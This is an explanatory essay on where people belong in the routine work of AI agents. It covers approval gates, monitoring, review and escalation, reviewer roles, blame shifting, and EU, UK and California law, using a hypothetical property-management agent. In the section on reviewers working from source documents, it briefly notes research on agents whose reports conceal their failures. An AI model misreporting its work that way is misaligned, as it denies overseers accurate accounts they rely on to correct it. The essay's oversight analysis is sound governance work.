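# When a human should remain in the routine work of AI agents

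## How an AI agent works and where a person can stand in its work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. It receives a goal, takes a step towards it, reads the result and picks the next step, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent may take dozens of steps before reporting back to a person.

Because a wrong step can cost money or hurt somebody, developers, consultants and legislators often recommend a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines this as an approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation, for instance by validating its output or making decisions. With agents, it often means that a person presses "approve" before the agent acts. People who get many such requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to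 stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. A person can therefore be present at every step and still check very little. The remaining questions are which parts of an agent's normal work need a person, and where in the work that person should be.

### From a request to a chain of actions

The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. A language model alone can write a payment order but cannot pay anyone. It interacts with the outside world through tools, which are functions a developer gives it, each with a name and a description of the inputs it requires. Each action an agent takes through a tool is a tool call.

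*How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how a model uses tools. The developer's program sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model replies with a structured message that names a tool and fills in the details. For example, it might name a payment tool and give a contractor's name, an invoice number and a sum. Ordinary software outside the model then carries out the operation and sends back the result. The model reads it and either requests another tool or finishes with an answer. The model itself never executes anything. Oversight depends on this, because the software can hold a request back before carrying it out.

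Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides systems that use a language model and tools into workflows, in which programmers set the order of the steps in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps.

A hypothetical property-management company has handed its office work to an agent, which schedules repairs, pays contractors, drafts letters to tenants, screens applicants for vacant flats and prepares eviction notices. The example is plausible. RealPage's *Best Use Cases for AI in Property Management in 2026* advertises agents that coordinate vendors, review invoices, answer residents and prepare notices, while property staff keep control of decisions. In *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, Bisaha (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on landlords who use AI chatbots to deal with their tenants, and on one renter who just wanted help from a human.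 The hypothetical agent has more freedom than the ones RealPage advertises, because it can pay contractors and refuse applicants without a person's approval.

A tenant writes that the boiler has stopped. The agent looks up the flat and the lease, checks whether the boiler is under warranty, finds a heating engineer on the company's list, requests a visit, and writes to the tenant with the time. After the visit it reads the invoice, compares it with the quote and pays. This takes eight or nine tool calls, in an order that no programmer set in advance. If the engineer reports a cracked flue, the agent also has to get a second quote and urgently warn the tenant. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this kind of flexibility that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions, so somebody or something has to assess the agent's actions while it runs.

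Longer chains of steps are also more likely to contain an error. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all *k* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 99 percent per step, a chain of twenty steps comes out entirely right about 82 percent of the time. Real chains can do better or worse than this. An agent may notice a failed booking and repair it, or it may misread the flat number at the first step and make every later call for the wrong flat.

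Much of what an agent can do well or badly depends on things other than its model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) take a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), as their unit of analysis. M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory and permissions and passes on its tool calls. E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates the authority. In the example, U is the property-management company. The tenants are not part of S. They live with the consequences without having delegated anything, so Zhu and Cai argue that affected people need separate channels for notice, contestation and remedy.

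The harness is the natural place for a control. A developer can write "never pay without confirmation" into the model's instructions, but this works only if the model follows them. The harness can block the payment tool until someone confirms, whatever the model does. Tools that the AI provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, are an exception. They have usually finished running by the time the customer's software sees the operation, so the customer's main control is whether to switch them on.

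### Routine execution, and the work around it

Routine execution means an agent's normal day-to-day operation. It excludes design, testing and emergency shutdown, where nobody proposes to end human work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, makes a similar division. Its companion report on agents has separate parts on design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring.

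Designing the property company's agent includes deciding that it may pay repair invoices but has no access to the payroll account. Testing includes running the agent on last year's repair requests and comparing its bookings with those the staff made. The company needs people for design and testing, whether or not anyone later takes part in the agent's daily work.

Emergency shutdown happens while the agent is running, so the *Singapore Consensus* discusses it under operation, where it asks for stop mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. But the person who holds the off switch takes no part in the daily work and may have nothing to do for a year. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a kill switch tied to triggering events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in novel situations. It also notes that some consequential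 actions may be impossible to undo. If the property agent has made a hundred wrong payments, shutting it down prevents more but does not recover the money already sent.

The boundaries between these stages are not sharp. The *Singapore Consensus* treats its stages as a way of organising the subject, because agents in use meet situations that no test contained. For example, a company is both testing and operating a new agent when it has the agent book real repairs and staff check each booking.

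### Five places for a person

In an agent's routine work, a person can approve an action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, review the work afterwards, handle cases the agent hands over, or hear complaints. The person's role affects what they can see of the work and how much of it they can still change.

An approval gate is a point where the agent stops until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, gives the example of cancelling a customer's order. The developer marks the cancelling tool as one that needs approval. When the model requests that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it and saves the state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the request, which may be much later, the run continues from where it stopped. The guide allows "a person or policy" to decide, and its sample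 code approves every pending request in a loop. The gate therefore guarantees a pause, but not that a person reviews the action. When software, often another AI model, makes the decision instead of a person, the arrangement is an automated check.

The person at the gate sees the proposed action and its details before anything has happened, so all of it can still change. The history behind the request is harder to see. A request to pay a plumber £840 looks the same whether or not the agent matched the invoice to the right flat. Some products let the approver edit the action as well as accept or refuse it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes permissions that users set for each action (always allow, needs approval, block) and a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts. Approving a plan means fewer interruptions but less detail. Zhu and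 Cai observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single call, while someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), calls on organisations to define the checkpoints, or gates, at which a human must approve. The framework names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the held action, so that a payment awaiting approval would not delay the next tenant's repair. A gate works only if the agent asks before it acts. If the agent asks whether to send an eviction notice that it has already sent, Zhu and Cai would call this notification rather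 than control.

Watching is a looser arrangement in which the agent proceeds without asking while a person follows its actions on a screen and can pause, redirect or stop it. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, for instance, had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The watcher sees the steps in order, which a person at a gate may never see. The watcher can change the steps still to come, but completed steps stand unless someone can undo them, so the watcher has to recognise trouble before the agent takes a damaging action. This is difficult when the agent works quickly. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must follow actions and outputs that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

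A person who reviews the agent's work afterwards has more time. The reviewer reads the log, which records tool calls and their results, or examines the finished work, perhaps a day's worth in one batch. The reviewer can see the whole chain of steps and also the outcomes, which neither the approver nor the watcher could know. How much the reviewer can still change depends on the action. Staff can move a wrongly scheduled repair, but they probably can't recover a payment to a contractor who has since closed the business. When an action is irreversible, review can only protect later tenants, through a corrected instruction or a narrower permission. Some systems reduce this problem by holding results back. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a form of review in which the agent acts but a person inspects the results before the system commits them. A simple example is a letter that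 stays in the drafts folder until someone checks it in the afternoon.

Under the fourth arrangement, the agent handles ordinary cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Zhu and Cai list what agents hand over: missing information, irreversible actions, conflicts between policies, requests for credentials, physical tasks, and judgments for which a human has to accept responsibility. The person sees a selected case, ideally with the reason for its selection, and can usually still decide it freely because the agent has stopped. The person doesn't see the other cases, so it matters a great deal who or what does the selecting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes reviews that a preset rule triggers, reviews that the agent requests when it is uncertain, and reviews that the coordinating software starts when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. If an agent confidently misreads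 an applicant's payslip and refuses the application, it will not request a review, but a rule that sends every refusal to a member of staff would still put the case in front of a person.

A person can handle complaints, which come from outside the system. A rejected applicant might write that the agent has confused her with someone of the same name, or a tenant might dispute the arrears behind a notice. The person handling the complaint sees the result and information that the agent may never have had. They can reverse the decision, apologise or pay compensation, but often can't undo its effects, because by then another family may have moved into the flat. Complaints also help only people who learn that a decision has gone against them and know whom to write to.

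One person may occupy several of these places and have other work as well. Mitchell and colleagues stress that an agent's user is often also its overseer. In the property company, the manager who wants the month's invoices cleared by Friday may also be responsible for stopping the wrong ones.

### Five grounds for keeping a person

Five grounds could justify a human place in the agent's routine execution, and different steps of the property company's work raise them.

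| Ground | Step in the example |
|---|---|
| The law requires a person: some statutes demand human involvement in certain decisions about people. | Turning down an applicant on the strength of the agent's screening |
| Rights or safety are at stake: a mistake could cost someone a home, an income or their health. | Preparing an eviction notice, or deciding how urgent a reported smell of gas is |
| Errors are hard to reverse: nobody can undo the action, or only at a cost far above that of preventing it. | Paying a contractor |
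| The system is still new: its record does not yet justify reducing human review. | Scheduling repairs in the agent's first months |
| Quality is hard to test: experts can recognise good work, but no available automatic test measures it well. | Drafting a letter to a tenant who has fallen behind with the rent after a death in the family |

More than one ground for keeping a person involved can apply to the same step. Sending an eviction notice affects the tenant's rights, may fall under a legal requirement and is hard to reverse once the tenant has acted on it. None of the grounds applies to looking up a lease once the agent has a good record of doing so. Whichever of the five grounds applies, whoever keeps a person in the process should state what that person is there to achieve.

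## What the person is there for, and why it should be stated

The property company could involve a staff member in every refusal of an applicant to catch the agent's mistakes, to explain the decision, to be held responsible for it, or to reassure the owners. Each purpose calls for a different kind of person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that policymakers who want a person in an automated decision rarely say what that person should do. The three law professors argue that unless the purpose is stated, nobody can tell whether the person improves the system or whether the rule requiring one has worked.

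### Nine roles for a person

Crootof and her co-authors list nine roles, and one person often fills several of them. They had decision-making algorithms in mind, such as medical software and fraud detection, but the roles fit agents as well. In the property company they might look like this:

| Role | Example | What the person needs | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Noticing that the agent read a weekly wage as a monthly one | The original documents and the power to change the result | The share of known errors the person catches |
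| Resilience | Booking repairs by hand when the agent fails | Recent practice and a way to stop the agent | Drills without the agent |
| Justification | Explaining a refusal to the applicant | Insight into the grounds for the decision | Whether the reasons given are the real ones |
| Dignity | Hearing a tenant out before an eviction notice goes out | Time and a readiness to listen | Whether the tenant could put their case |
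| Accountability | Answering for a wrong payment | Authority, information, judgment and time | Whether the person who answers had control |
| Stand-in | Signing a form to show that the company has done something | Presence | Whether the signature is there |
| Friction | Slowing down a run of a hundred payments | The power to delay | Whether errors surface during the delay |
| "Warm body" | Keeping the lettings clerk employed | A job | Whether the job survives |
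| Interface | Entering a repair request for a tenant who telephones | Knowledge of the system | Whether such tenants get their repairs |

Correction covers several tasks. The reviewer may fix a factual error, adjust a sound general recommendation to an unusual case, or counteract a bias against a group. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the unusual case with software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness would discount the estimate, even though it is correct for patients who can have a transfusion.

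Their example of error correction comes from Michigan, where a state system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and seized wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Taken at face value, the figures show that reviewers helped a great deal but still left almost half of the accusations they reviewed false. An agency could call that a success if it only wanted a person to look at each case, but not if it wanted to stop false accusations.

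The role also determines how much power the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand them but does not necessarily need the power to change them, and someone who is there only to absorb liability needs neither that understanding nor that power.

The expertise needed also depends on what the person is there to do. A bookkeeper who is good at spotting duplicate invoices may be the wrong person to speak to a bereaved tenant about arrears. Dinstein and Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advise organisations to settle the goal before choosing the person. A reviewer checking for accuracy has to know the subject matter, and one checking for compliance has to know the law. They would choose experienced service staff with authority over refunds for a customer chatbot, and people with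 recruiting experience for a tool that screens CVs.

An organisation may also hide a person's real role behind a stated one. Crootof and colleagues point out that people who want to protect their jobs often argue that the system needs them to catch its errors. Sometimes it does, but if the real aim is to save the job, the argument keeps people from considering other remedies for the errors, such as a better algorithm. Crootof and colleagues don't object to protecting jobs, or to giving up some accuracy for dignity, but they want these reasons stated openly so that people can debate the trade-offs.

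### The person who absorbs the blame

Accountability is the role that most easily goes wrong. A company can make someone responsible for a result by putting their name on a form, without giving them any control over the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a person who had limited control over an automated system but bears the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

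One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had gained most of their experience in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American news reports nevertheless led with the pilots' failure. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but objects that responsibility stayed with them even though control had spread to designers, managers and software.

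Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A technician could trigger the fault by typing quickly, and the machine then indicated that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, not the technician. Elish suggests that timing contributed to this, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her argument rests on a few well-known accidents and their coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. It also concerns public blame more than legal liability.

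An approval gate can easily reproduce this pattern. Suppose a clerk at the property company approves 150 payments in an afternoon from one-line summaries, and one of them goes to a fraudster. The log contains the clerk's name but not that of the manager who decided on one-line summaries and 150 payments. Under the test in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), accountable people need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment, and people in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion.

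*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses Elish's term for a different danger. If regulators write as though an agent decides or understands things, blame may fall on the agent, and then no person is held responsible. The paper would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent. That would protect the clerk, but it goes too far if the clerk had good evidence and plenty of time and approved the payment anyway.

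### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Requiring a reviewer can lead to the wrong person being blamed after a failure, but it can also do harm earlier, when an institution decides whether to use a system. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and some demand "meaningful" human input. He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies assume.

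If Green is right, the policies not only fail but also let officials adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. His clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change sentences, and if it is, the court's worries about error and bias remain. He also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

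Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the task, given how much individual judgment the task requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm by testing the two together, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would have to keep monitoring how people and the algorithm work together after launch. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. He doesn't want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms in general.

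He supports his claim about legitimacy with examples and reasoning, but he did not measure whether agencies with oversight rules adopt more bad algorithms than agencies without them. His proposal for public approval fits a government better than a property company. The demand for evidence fits both, since a landlord who tells applicants that a person reviews every refusal is using that review to ask for their trust.

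*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, takes the criticism further. A person can judge whether a narrow tool's output makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so meaningful review takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. The paper calls it incoherent to expect both the saving and the review. This is true of work that a reviewer can check only by doing it again, such as weighing a complicated application, but less true of work that is quicker to check than to do. The agent may need many steps to find an engineer and arrange a visit, but a bookkeeper can compare the invoice with the quote in a minute.

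### What imperfect review can still do

A reviewer who misses most errors may still deter people from cheating. Suppose a contractor considers adding £300 to an invoice, and the reviewer catches one padded invoice in ten. If a contractor who is caught loses future work worth £20,000, the expected loss is £2,000, far more than the £300 gain. Deterrence works only on people who know about the check and respond to it, so it does not stop an agent from misreading a number. The company could also deter contractors by checking a random sample of invoices after payment, which requires a person but no approval gate.

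Review may also leave a record. Software can record what the agent did, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that such records, captured at the time, should replace the agent's own explanations of its behaviour. To add much to the log, a reviewer has to write down a reason, such as why the company refused an applicant whose income met the threshold, rather than just tick a box.

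The strongest reply is that affected people need someone to appeal to. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give this a philosophical basis in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she had to approve each reply, so she sets rules, values and conditions for handing a case back to her, inspects the results, and revises her instructions. When something goes wrong, she owes the people affected an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. In the property company, it would fall on the manager who set the screening rules, not on the clerk who pressed the button.

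These are good reasons to keep a person somewhere in the process, but weaker reasons to have one approve every action. Green's objection still applies wherever an institution presents its reviewer as a safeguard against error. A company that keeps a reviewer to deter fraud should not tell its owners that the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes.

### A purpose statement in six parts

None of these works prescribes a form for stating a person's purpose, but their requirements fit into six parts: what failure the person is there to prevent, what evidence they see, what power they have to change the outcome, how much time they have, how success is measured, and what would end or change the role. The two example statements below are for the property company and use invented figures.

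| | Contractor payments over £500, or to a new or changed bank account | Refusals of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to be prevented | The company pays the wrong party, the wrong amount, or for work that nobody did. | The company refuses someone because of a mistaken identity, a misread document or a circumstance that its rules overlook, or gives no reason that the applicant can dispute. |
| Evidence shown | The bookkeeper sees the invoice, the quote, the tenant's confirmation of the repair, and the date on which the bank details last changed. | The lettings officer reads the application and original documents and notes a provisional view. Only then does she see the agent's recommendation. |
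| Power to change the outcome | She can refuse, correct or hold any payment, and telephone the contractor. | She can accept the applicant, ask for more documents or keep the flat open, without a supervisor's consent. |
| Time allowed | Five minutes for each payment, and at most 30 payments a day. A payment may wait overnight. | Twenty minutes for each file. The flat stays open for three working days after a refusal, so that the applicant can reply. |
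| Measure of success | The share of planted faulty invoices that she catches, the wrong payments that surface later, and the correct payments that she makes late. | How often a colleague who decides a random sample of files afresh agrees with her, and whether the file supports the reasons in her letters. |
| Condition for ending or changing the role | After six months the manager runs an automated check on the same planted invoices. If it does at least as well, she reviews only changed bank details. If she catches fewer than eight in ten, the manager redesigns the role. | The manager reviews the role every six months. If misread documents become rare, the officer stops rechecking figures but continues to give reasons and hear objections. |

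Both reviewers work from source documents because agents can give misleading accounts of what they have done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures, and they insist that an overseer must be able to inspect the process independently. The lettings officer forms her own view before she sees the recommendation because, as Green notes, people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision first.

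Including the time allowance in the statement can reveal that the job is impossible before anyone loses a flat. If the agent proposes 120 refusals a week, twenty minutes for each comes to 40 hours, which is one full-time post. If the company has budgeted for one four-hour afternoon, the officer has two minutes per file and cannot read the documents.

Neither statement includes how often the reviewer overrules the agent. Frequent agreement is what one would expect if the agent is usually right, though some official guidance treats it as a sign of rubber-stamping. A reviewer can also raise the number of overrides by rejecting correct payments, and the research that Green surveys suggests that people often overrule algorithms for the worse. The planted invoices help the manager tell whether the reviewer of a good agent is careful or careless, because the manager already knows the right answers.

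### Empty purposes and purposes without a number

A stated purpose can still be empty. "To ensure responsible and fair outcomes" doesn't specify what failure the person should prevent, and almost any result is compatible with it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the careless use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies advertise environmental virtues they may not have. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If no effect is evident, they advise readers to suspect humanwashing. More concretely, the property company can ask which payments would turn out differently if the bookkeeper were away for a month.

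Filling in all six parts does not guarantee a real role either. The bookkeeper may on paper have the power to hold a payment, but if the manager complains every time a contractor is paid late, she will soon stop using it. Baum and colleagues distinguish between a role that someone carries out and one that an organisation has only assigned, and a document can establish only the assignment. The statement may even become the kind of reassurance Green warns about, a completed form that makes a poor system look safe. The protection against this is a measure that can show poor results, and a person other than the statement's author who looks at the results and can act on them.

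The opposite worry is that some valuable roles have no measurable purpose. A review of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* on the legal website Jotwell defends the principle that anyone who dispenses justice should be subject to the laws they apply. A machine that made fewer errors than any judge would still not meet this condition. The principle applies most directly to courts and less clearly to landlords, but many people would feel similarly about learning from software that they must leave their home.

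Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the weaker version, the person does something for the individual concerned, such as listening, considering their circumstances or letting them contest the decision. The company can check whether that happened, even if it can't put a number on its value. In the stronger version, the presence of a human shows respect in itself, which no test could confirm or refute. A company that believes this can still state it as the purpose, but it should then justify the cost on those grounds and not claim that the person also makes the decisions more accurate. So it seems reasonable to require a stated purpose for every role, but a numerical target only for roles meant to change measurable results.

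A list of failures also leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. An experienced bookkeeper may notice that three apparently unrelated contractors share an address, although no one asked her to check. This is an advantage of having people involved, but letting them intervene however they see fit can be dangerous. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Elish also examines, operators with misleading instruments shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had correctly started. The company could therefore ask the bookkeeper to report anything odd and let her pause the payments concerned, but have a manager investigate before anyone changes the accounts. After a year, her reports would give the company some idea of whether this part of her job is worth keeping.

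## Where the law requires a person, and what it asks of them

Where a law requires a person, the property company must include one, and its purpose statement has to start from that requirement. Most of these laws concern decisions about people rather than an agent's individual actions, and they take four forms.

| Form | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on solely automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Takes a real part in the decision before it is final |
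| A right to human review | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of that regulation; California's privacy regulations | Reconsiders a decision when the affected person asks |
| A duty to design and staff oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Monitors the system and can override or stop it |
| A duty that a professional decide | California's law on health insurance denials | Makes the decision |

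The property company lets flats in Britain, so UK law applies to it. Suppose it also lets flats in Dublin and Los Angeles, so that the other rules apply too.

### Limits on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Refusing someone a home has a comparable effect, so in Dublin the agent may not normally make that decision alone.

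A company may automate the whole decision under three exceptions: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Consent would be a weak basis for the property company, because it must be freely given, and someone who urgently needs a flat cannot realistically refuse.

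Under the guidelines on Article 22 that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a clerk merely clicks "refuse" each time the agent recommends it, the decision is still "solely" automated.

Companies may also try to avoid the requirement by splitting the work, so that one calculates a score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. When the applicant asked how the agency had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it had only supplied information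 and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would get no explanation. The credit agency would not have to give one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The judges also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

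With an agent, the decision that matters in law may come several steps before the visible one. Suppose a screening firm sends the property company a score for each applicant in Dublin, and the staff refuse nearly everyone who scores below 60. The screening firm may be taking automated decisions, even though the property company makes the refusals. This is less likely to be the legal conclusion if a lettings officer reads the documents and regularly accepts people with low scores. But the Court did not define how heavily a company must rely on a score before the rule applies, so no one can say how often she would have to accept them.

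### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The existing article begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the proposed version begins by allowing companies to make such decisions if one of the same three conditions applies.

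The more practical change is to the contract exception. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so a company cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. If forty people apply for a flat, a lettings officer can read their files, so the property company would struggle to show that it needs full automation. The Commission's version would apply the exception whether or not a human could have made the decision, so the officer's availability would no longer count against the company.

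EDRi (2026), a European association of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The EDPB (the board of national data protection authorities) and the EDPS (the supervisor of the EU's own institutions) were milder in their joint statement, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Their strongest criticism concerns a narrower definition of personal data. They list Article 22 among the changes that need fine-tuning and ask lawmakers to clarify it so that it becomes meaningful and legally sound.

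The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have moved back towards the existing text. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions. But it keeps the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Under this recital, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". So even if the article stays as it is,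 the property company could gain an argument for letting its agent refuse applicants without a human.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, among others, but does not mention Article 22. The Council cannot start talks with the European Parliament until Parliament has its own position. In June, two parliamentary committees produced a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By early December, a split within the EPP, the largest party group, had halted Parliament's negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the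 Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### Rights to human review

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the prohibition in the UK's own copy of Article 22 with permission subject to safeguards. A company may now let a machine take a significant decision alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including the company's own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

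In return, the company must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In London, the agent may therefore refuse an applicant without anyone looking at her file, but a member of staff has to deal with her case if she objects.

The four articles don't require the company to keep the flat free until then. The example purpose statement for refusals keeps it open for three working days, so it gives applicants more than UK law does.

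UK law enforcement bodies follow parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They may withhold the safeguards when necessary, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the affected person does not ask. This makes sense because a suspect may not know about the decision. The same approach could suit other situations where people are unlikely to complain, but the general rules for companies contain no such duty.

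California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must tell people in advance and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

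The applicant in Los Angeles would therefore learn before the decision that software may make it. The company would choose whether to let applicants opt out of the software or appeal to a person afterwards. If it expects few appeals, offering them is cheaper, because only the people who appeal need a reviewer. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than roughly $26 million, so they don't cover many small landlords.

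A right to review does not always guarantee a human reviewer. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions, but in 2019 the president vetoed a clause that would have required a human to do the review.

### Duties to design and staff oversight

Unlike the laws described so far, which cover decisions about individuals, the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and the management of electricity and water supplies.

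Under Article 14, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Many policies that call for a human in the loop state no such purpose. The risks covered by Article 14 include those from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider can build controls into the system, specify measures for its customers to carry out, or do both. These have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

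The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For a lettings officer who oversees the screening of applicants, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent confuses weekly and monthly wages, and notices when refusals suddenly double. |
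| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong | She checks original documents even when the agent's summary sounds convincing. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance that the applicant will pay the rent. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She accepts an applicant whom the agent would have refused. |
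| Interrupt the system so that it comes to a safe halt | She stops the screening without leaving half of the applicants with a wrong letter. |

Having these abilities does not oblige her to check each result. Article 14 would allow an approval gate, but also an officer who watches the overall pattern and intervenes when something looks wrong. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider cannot meet that duty for its customer, and a good stop button is of little use if nobody has time to watch the system.

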